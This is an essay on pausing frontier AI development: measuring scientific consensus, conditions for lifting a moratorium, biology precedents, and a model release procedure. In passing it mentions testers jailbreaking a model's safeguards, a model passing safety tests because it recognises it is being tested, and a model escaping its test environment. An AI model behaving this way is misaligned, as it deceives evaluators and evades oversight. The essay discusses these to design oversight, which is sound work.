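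Other dissenters think present harms matter more. Critics told Scientific American that speculation about the future distracts people from discrimination, loss of privacy and threats to workers' rights. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly want policymakers to concentrate on risks that already concern the public. They have a strong case that a halt on larger models would do little for someone whom an existing model has treated unfairly, but such critics need not oppose a halt. Most UCL respondents thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities, and some might support a moratorium to reduce that influence. They would then want different conditions met before the moratorium was lifted.

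A further objection is that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, have argued. Cotra disagrees with them about the danger but has some sympathy with the argument. She expects that if governments accepted weaker evidence in general, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write good AI rules. But she worries that the danger from AI may arrive before the evidence meets the usual standard of proof.

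### What counts as a "broad scientific consensus"

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that "it will be done safely and ...". The words "will be done" make this condition hard to meet, because a scientist might believe that a careful team could build superintelligence safely and still doubt that the companies trying to build it would be careful enough.

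The signers didn't say whose opinion counts. The UCL team found 165,226 people who had posted papers in AI and related fields in about four years, and AI Impacts found about 20,000 who had published at leading venues. Even if all 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had published, they would make up 0.7% of the larger group and 6% of the smaller one. A wide definition includes people who apply AI to crop diseases and have never studied the risks of AI, while a narrow one, such as the 272 Delphi experts, lets whoever draws up the list decide much of the result.

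They also didn't say what share of scientists is enough for a consensus. Under a two-thirds rule in 1986, physicists would have had a consensus in favour of laboratory research (77%) but none against deployment (62%). A simple majority rule would have produced a consensus on both. At 90%, any tenth of the profession could block a decision, including people who would oppose building superintelligence whatever the evidence.

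Scientists may also stay divided even after more discussion. The experts CFR surveyed split into two camps on how far frontier AI will spread, with few in between, because they disagreed about whether progress will keep requiring ever more computing power. A lasting split would keep the prohibition in force indefinitely under the 2025 wording, whereas the 2023 letter would have let companies resume after six months unless governments stopped them.

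Starting a short halt can reasonably require less scientific agreement than ending a long one. If scientists stop for three months because of a false alarm, they lose three months, but a mistaken decision to build superintelligence might be irreversible. This argument weakens as a halt gets longer, because the delay also harms people who would have benefited from better medicines.

### When a profession excludes those who disagree

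A moratorium enforced through professional penalties makes scientific consensus less reliable as evidence for keeping it. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 researchers think the forbidden work is too dangerous and 400 don't. If half of the 400 leave the profession or lose their standing in it, the majority rises from 60% to 75%. If half of the remaining dissenters then keep quiet, a public count will show 86% agreement, although nobody has changed their mind.

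The value of a consensus as evidence depends on how much more likely it is to form if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose that in a field open to dissent, researchers would agree that a system is dangerous 90% of the time if it is, and 10% of the time if it isn't. Someone who began with even odds should then be 90% sure of the danger after learning that they agree. If the field excludes dissenters, the figures might be 95% and 60%, because researchers would often agree that a system is dangerous even when it isn't. The same person should then be only 61% sure.

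A finding that a system is safe, unlike a finding that it is dangerous, would be especially convincing from a profession that had excluded AI enthusiasts. But that profession would also be slow to reach such a finding, so excluding enthusiasts makes a pause harder to end.

Sponsors can also exclude critics. According to Physics Today, Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate at his confirmation hearing that he wasn't keen to fund researchers who spoke out against the department's aims. If the Pentagon had followed that policy strictly, a later survey of its grant holders would have found strong support for missile defence because outspoken opponents would not have received grants.

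AI companies may produce a similar effect without a policy. The people who know most about unreleased models work for the companies that build them, and many own shares that would lose value if development halted. Those who think the work is too dangerous are less likely to join and more likely to leave, as Jacob Coxon did. According to Common Dreams, Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June 2026, backed Coxon's warning and said that many of the people doing this work think it could wipe out humanity.

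However, being paid by an AI company doesn't reliably stop people from speaking about the danger. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% while leading a team at Anthropic. In the UCL survey, researchers at companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI, but RAI UK reports that about 3% of researchers in both industry and academia named existential risk. Safety researchers also have an interest, since their jobs depend on others taking the danger seriously.

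### Making agreement more believable

Anonymous polling would help most with company staff. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears when they talk to the press. If he is right, their public statements understate the concern inside the companies. Pollsters could draw a random sample from a list of authors and known staff, as they did with physicists in 1986, and follow up with those who don't reply. They could use the same sample to survey researchers' willingness to stop work.

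Survey organisers should publish the results separately for company researchers, academics and people who study AI's effects on society. If 80% of academics and 75% of company researchers thought a system was too dangerous to build, financial interests could hardly explain the agreement. An overall figure would hide whether the groups agreed, especially as 77% of respondents to the UCL survey worked at universities or research organisations.

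Panel members should declare their shares, grants and consulting work, and anyone with a large stake in a particular system could give evidence about it but not vote. Excluding everyone with a financial interest would leave too few people who understand how companies train frontier models. The experts in the CFR survey named the capture of regulators by AI companies as one of their main fears, so the companies shouldn't choose their own representatives. The panel should also include sceptics such as LeCun and publish dissenting opinions in full.

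Exclusion does less harm to the evidence if the profession punishes people only for doing forbidden work, and never for arguing that the work is safe. The case of Charles Thomas, who lost his grants for months after calling the dangers of recombinant DNA imaginary, shows how easily the two become confused. Researchers who break the moratorium could lose their posts and still receive the survey. Pollsters would also have to repeat the survey often. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* warned in early 2025 that opinion in this field shifts so quickly that results from a few years earlier may no longer hold.

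## Conditions for lifting the pause

Researchers who agree to halt a kind of work also have to agree on what would let them resume it. A condition for resuming fails if it lets the work restart while the danger remains, or if it requires something that nobody can show.

Stricter conditions for lifting the pause make it less likely that a dangerous system is approved, but more likely that a safe one is blocked. Suppose a developer must pass five safety tests, and a safe system has an 80% chance of passing each. If the results are independent, the safe system passes all five only 33% of the time. With only one test, a dangerous system is more likely to pass by luck. If it has a 5% chance of passing and its developer can keep submitting slightly different versions, the chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts is 40%.

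Past treaties offer little guidance on when to lift a pause. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly cover members who want to leave early.

### Seven kinds of condition

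Finke imagines that China and the members of NATO have capped the compute anyone may use to train an AI system, and asks when they should raise the cap. The paper grades seven kinds of condition on four criteria:

- accuracy, or whether meeting the condition shows that the risk has really fallen, even if companies work hard to meet it for its own sake;
- verifiability, or whether all members can tell that someone has met it;
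- sovereignty, or how free a state remains to leave if it changes its mind;
- precedent, or whether earlier agreements have used it successfully.

Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
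| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Later specification | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

An agreement without a release condition normally ends only if every member consents, so it could outlast the danger. A fixed term is the easiest condition to verify, but the end date is unrelated to safety, and companies that expect the limits to lapse can spend the time preparing to race.

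Arms control treaties often let a state withdraw after "extraordinary events". The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the treaty limiting missile defences. For an AI agreement, such an event might be a country outside it starting to build a data centre large enough to catch up. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build.

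Waiting for a period without serious AI incidents seems to deserve a lower grade for accuracy than medium. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 5%, there would still be a 77% chance of five years without one. Those years would also provide evidence about the systems in use during the halt, not the stronger ones that would follow it. And as Finke points out, someone who wanted to keep the halt could cause incidents on purpose.

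A single global project would remove the competition that makes companies hurry, but it would still need its own rules for when to go ahead, and states might hesitate to create something so powerful. Progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with effects such as cyberattacks and mass unemployment, is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, but nobody has worked out how to measure it. Members could therefore begin the pause now and write the condition for lifting it later, when they know more.

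The paper's recommendation combines several of these. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social upheaval. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. After extraordinary events, states could withdraw with four months' notice.

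If the agreement ends unless members extend it, a state that wants to resume development can reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. If the agreement continues unless members end it, a state that wants a permanent ban can use the same tactic to keep the pause in place. Members should choose the default deliberately, because it determines whether a deadlock ends the pause or prolongs it indefinitely.

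### When the parties are researchers

Researchers can leave a halt simply by going back to work, without the notice a state gives when it leaves a treaty. If 10% of the people who had stopped dropped out each year, 59% would remain after five years. Few could afford to stay away that long, and the pledge proposed in May 2026 was for a halt lasting months. A researchers' halt therefore needs either short, renewable terms or a rule that lets people keep working on everything below the limit.

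Researchers also control fewer of the possible conditions. They can do the safety research, but they can't found a global project or make governments plan for mass unemployment. If they made lifting the pause depend on such plans, governments could prolong it by doing nothing.

Thousands of people can't unanimously agree to lift a pause, so before it begins they need to choose someone to make that decision for them. Otherwise it will probably fall to the most prominent people in the field, who are often the most eager to resume.

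### How influenza researchers ended their own pause

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread between people. In 2011, groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin submitted papers on altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans.

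After a public outcry, 39 influenza researchers, including both leaders, announced a 60-day pause on 20 January 2012. It covered work that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. It also covered experiments on live viruses that had already spread between ferrets, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012).

The researchers soon replaced the end date with a condition. In February, experts at a World Health Organization meeting recommended continuing the pause until the relevant authorities had clarified the safety and security rules for such research, and the researchers agreed. By October, three of them, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, wanted to end the pause. In *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*, they argued that some countries had met the conditions, others nearly had, and waiting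 for every government was unreasonable.

On 23 January 2013, 40 researchers declared the pause over. *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre et al., 2013) says the pause was meant to explain the benefits of the work, describe the safety measures, and give governments and organisations time to review their policies. The researchers could achieve the first two aims by publishing articles and speaking at meetings. None of the aims required an independent finding that the benefits outweighed the risks, and the signers reached that conclusion themselves.

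Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible" for this reason. *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), from the University of Minnesota news service CIDRAP, reports that he also criticised official meetings at which many speakers had a stake in the research. An editorial in *Nature* agreed that an independent analysis was still missing, though it credited the pause with prompting closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits. Michael Osterholm, who directs the centre that publishes CIDRAP, supported the research but said that nobody had resolved how to share its results safely.

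The researchers told colleagues to wait wherever governments had not yet set the rules, including in the United States and in projects abroad with American funding. Kawaoka's work remained on hold, but Fouchier planned to resume within weeks the part of his that didn't use American money, so the remaining restraint came largely from the funder.

The scientific argument made by Fouchier and his co-authors also has a counterpart in AI. They said they couldn't fully assess the danger without doing more of the experiments they had paused. If that is reason enough to resume, almost any halt on risky research will end before anyone knows whether it should.

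### The US funding pause

A series of laboratory accidents in 2014 led to a second halt, though none involved this research. On 17 October the US government stopped funding work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. The pause was to last until a broad deliberative process had produced a new policy (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Agency heads could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

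This time a contractor produced an independent analysis of risks and benefits, delivered in April 2016, and a federal advisory board recommended rules the following month. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review procedure in December 2017, three years and two months after the pause began. The procedure ended the pause only for research funded by that department, and other departments needed their own procedures.

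Reviewers had to consider whether the new virus was a credible source of a future pandemic, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the potential benefits justified the risks. The condition for lifting the pause was a process that produced standards for judging each project. This condition is better than the 60-day limit or a vague demand for safety because research can resume one project at a time.

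The weakness was deciding which projects needed review. Only four went through review in seven years. The department approved two with changes, funded the harmless parts of one and rejected one. But when researchers surveyed biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did work that might create such pathogens. Epstein concludes that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the research was escaping review.

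Warmbrod, Montague and Gronvall (2021), in *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, blame much of the trouble on the term "gain of function", which could describe almost any experiment in which microbes evolve. They also note that the main fear was at first that someone would steal a virus or copy a published method, and later that a virus would escape by accident. A condition for lifting a pause that addresses only the original fear may be out of date by the time researchers meet it.

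The halt returned in May 2025, when President Trump suspended federal funding until officials had written a safer and more enforceable policy, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). The policy came out in July 2026 and banned federal funding for the most dangerous experiments outright. The American Society for Microbiology objected that its broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

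### Genome editing and "broad societal consensus"

Scientists set a much harder test for heritable genome editing. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with edited embryos until researchers had resolved the safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. They encouraged laboratory research in the meantime and said people should revisit the question regularly.

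The consensus requirement gave the public a say, which the influenza researchers never offered. But the organisers didn't specify which society had to agree, how to measure agreement or who would announce it. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human gene editing is a social and political matter* noted that the summit was not designed to produce a consensus even among its own participants.

The second summit opened in Hong Kong in November 2018, just after He Jiankui announced the birth of the edited twins. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), the committee still considered the risks too great for clinical trials, but thought the time had come to define a responsible path towards them. Its criteria included independent oversight, a compelling medical need, no reasonable alternative and long-term monitoring of the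 children. It asked for attention to effects on society, but no longer made societal consensus a condition.

At the third summit, in London in 2023, the organisers said that heritable genome editing remained unacceptable for the time being because it didn't meet the necessary safety and efficacy standards and the rules to govern it were not in place. They called public debate important for deciding whether anyone should ever use the technology, but didn't say what result would be enough.

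The test thus moved from public agreement to a list that specialists and regulators could check, and then partly back. There is a good case for the list, because researchers cannot work towards a condition that nobody can measure. But the same community that set the test later softened it, without any sign that the public had agreed. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence similarly requires public support, and AI companies would have far more money to press for a softer requirement.

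### What could count as evidence of safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A developer might claim that a model won't help a novice make a biological weapon, citing evidence that the model lacks the necessary information or that safeguards stop it from providing that information. Reviewers can challenge whichever step looks weakest. But the developer writes the argument and may leave out a danger that none of its staff has thought of.

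Developers can test resistance to misuse by paying people to break the safeguards. Finke describes a contest in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected system. They often succeeded on single tasks, but none succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the contest to the public, several people completed all ten within five days. Three thousand hours is also very little compared with ordinary use, since a million people who each used a model for an hour a week would reach that total in about half an hour.

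Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Many hope to break the computation into "features", each corresponding to a concept people can understand. A condition for lifting the pause could require a complete set of features that accounts for everything a model produces, but researchers have not agreed on how to tell when a set is complete. Others want mathematical proof that a system will stay within stated limits. That would be the strongest evidence, but many people in the field consider it unattainable.

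Outside evaluators can check a company's claims, but the company may keep their evidence from the public, as Anthropic did with much of METR's. The people deciding on release would need to see such evidence even if the public could not.

Different kinds of tests together provide much stronger evidence than repeated tests of one kind. Suppose reviewers think a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and they give it a test that a safe system passes 90% of the time and a dangerous one 5% of the time. A pass reduces the chance of danger to about 0.6%. Passing a second, independent test of the same quality reduces it to about 0.03%. But if the system passed both because it recognised that it was being tested, the second pass leaves the chance at about 0.6%.

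Whether a 0.6% risk is low enough depends on how much worse a catastrophe would be than another year of waiting. If it would be 1,000 times as bad, the risk should be below 0.1% before work resumes. Few people could defend exact numbers for either harm, but if a panel refuses to state any, developers won't know how much evidence it wants.

### Judging a system that nobody has built

All of this evidence comes from existing systems. The pause forbids building stronger ones, so researchers have to use weaker models to infer how stronger ones would behave. A safeguard may work on a weaker model only because that model isn't capable enough to get around it.

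In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher, who work for MIRI, would lift a worldwide halt only when there is "justified confidence" that advanced AI will not cause a catastrophe. They expect reaching that point to take years or decades, since the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for solving the known safety problems. In the meantime, they would permit more kinds of AI work as understanding improved. Their condition is a reasonable goal, but it doesn't specify what researchers would have to show next year.

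Finke proposes raising the compute cap gradually, in a series of steps. Going from 10²⁴ operations, the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty, to 10²⁷ would take three steps if each multiplied the cap by ten, or seven if each tripled it. Smaller steps take longer, but researchers have to extrapolate less because each new model is closer to one they have already studied.

The size of a step also depends on algorithms. If researchers triple the compute cap in a year when better algorithms also make it possible to reach a given ability with a third of the compute, the real increase is ninefold. The table shows the yearly growth in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms.

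| Change in the cap | Algorithms improve 3 times | Algorithms improve 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| Tripled | 9 times | 30 times |
| Unchanged | 3 times | 10 times |
| Cut to a third | No growth | 3.3 times |

If algorithms became ten times more efficient in a year, researchers who wanted to raise effective compute about threefold would have to cut the cap on training compute to a third. They would need to explain to the public and their employers why a lower cap was a relaxation.

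A run of safe steps is only limited evidence that the next one will be safe. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for judging from a track record alone, puts the chance that the next step goes wrong at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* safe steps, which is still one in eight after six. Researchers can justify more confidence only if they understand why the earlier steps were safe. One way to test their understanding is to have them predict, before each step, what the new model will be able to do and which safeguards will fail. If their predictions are poor, they shouldn't take the next step, even if nothing bad has happened.

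### Coordinated pausing

An early design linked the start and end of a pause to the same kind of evidence. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their frontier models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training or releasing it and similar models, and stop publishing related research. Other developers would do the same once they heard of the result. They would all resume only after someone had analysed the danger, put precautions in place and shown that the models met a safety threshold.

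Alaga and Schuett suggest making the threshold for resuming development stricter than the one for stopping, with harder and more varied tests. If the two thresholds were the same, a small change in a model or in the wording of a test could end a pause a week after it began.

They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who enforces the pause and who ends it.

| Version | Who decides when to resume |
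|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing under public pressure | Each developer |
| A contract between developers | The developers together |
| One auditor for all developers | The auditor |
| A legal requirement | A regulator, advised by the auditor |

Alaga and Schuett considered the single auditor especially promising because it seemed useful and achievable. It would run the same tests at every developer and could tell them all about a failure without their having to negotiate. A contract between developers would raise antitrust problems, and a company might pay the penalty and carry on.

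Alaga and Schuett left much of the design open, including both thresholds and how similar another model must be before its developer has to stop. They also saw a risk that companies with different auditors might abuse the scheme, since a company that had fallen behind could welcome a pause to catch up. Testing itself can be dangerous, because evaluators try to bring out the behaviour they fear.

The 2023 scheme suits a situation where developers keep building until something fails, but under a moratorium the work stays halted until someone shows that it may resume. The scheme is therefore more useful after a release, when a failed test should bring the halt back.

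### A release procedure from start to finish

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026), which covers pathogens, offers a model for the paperwork. Scientists who seek federal money must state in writing whether their project could become dangerous. If it could, they and a review group at their institution assess the risks. A single national body then makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days.

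In an AI version, researchers might agree not to take part in training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a company might then want to run one of 3 × 10²⁶.

In January, the scientist who would lead the run applies for approval. The applicant should be a named person because professional norms apply to people, and that person could then lose their standing for a false statement. The application includes the planned compute, any improvement in algorithms since the last approved run, a forecast of the model's abilities, and a safety case on loss of control and misuse.

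In February, a review group checks the application. The US policy requires at least five experts with no conflict of interest. Most senior staff at an AI company own its shares, so the members would have to come from outside the company.

From March to May, a panel of 15 examines the evidence. Learned societies in several countries, including China, choose the members, who may not work for an AI developer or own shares in one. Independent evaluators work inside the company, repeat its main experiments on the strongest permitted model and try to steal the model's files. Other testers attack its safeguards. The panel also compares the company's previous forecast with what happened. All developers pay into a common fund for this work, so that no company chooses or pays its own examiners.

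The panel approves a run if at least 12 of its 15 members vote for it, and it publishes its reasons and any dissent. If it approves, researchers may work on that run without penalty, but only up to the approved limit. If it doesn't, the halt continues and the panel must say what further evidence would change its mind. The company may reapply after six months, but only twice for the same design, so that it can't win approval through repetition.

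When a disagreement is about facts, such as whether a safeguard can withstand a skilled attacker, each side could name a team. The two teams would agree on an experiment and on what each result would mean before running it. Experiments cannot settle disagreements about how much risk is acceptable, so the voting rule has to decide those.

Suppose the panel approves and training starts in June. The company pauses the run at agreed points so that evaluators can test the unfinished model. In July they find that it breaks into computer systems far more often than forecast. The lead scientist stops the run at once and tells the panel within 24 hours, the deadline in the US policy for reporting unexpectedly dangerous research. Developers of similar models stop too. The evaluators lock the model's files with a key that the company can't use alone, and the panel has 30 days to decide whether to continue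 the halt. To resume, the company must explain what went wrong and pass harder tests than the one its model failed.

The same rule would apply if a model escaped from its test environment, someone stole its files, the company shut out the evaluators, or the application turned out to be false. Developers would know these triggers in advance, so nobody would have to build a new coalition during an emergency.

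Few pathogen projects ever reached reviewers, so the panel would also need to look for projects that should have applied but didn't. The US government allows its review body to audit up to a quarter of the projects whose leaders declare them harmless. AI evaluators could similarly check a random sample of training runs just below the limit.

The profession could prevent an endless halt by borrowing the time limits in Finke's proposal. If no application had succeeded after five years, a new panel would have two years to rewrite the conditions while the halt continued. The halt would then end unless a majority of researchers voted to renew it. This risks resuming development too soon, but researchers are more likely to keep to a halt if they know they will get to vote on it again.

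A company could ignore the panel and train the model anyway. The panel could only tell researchers whether they could join the training run in good standing, so the procedure would restrain a company only if enough of its staff refused to work without approval.
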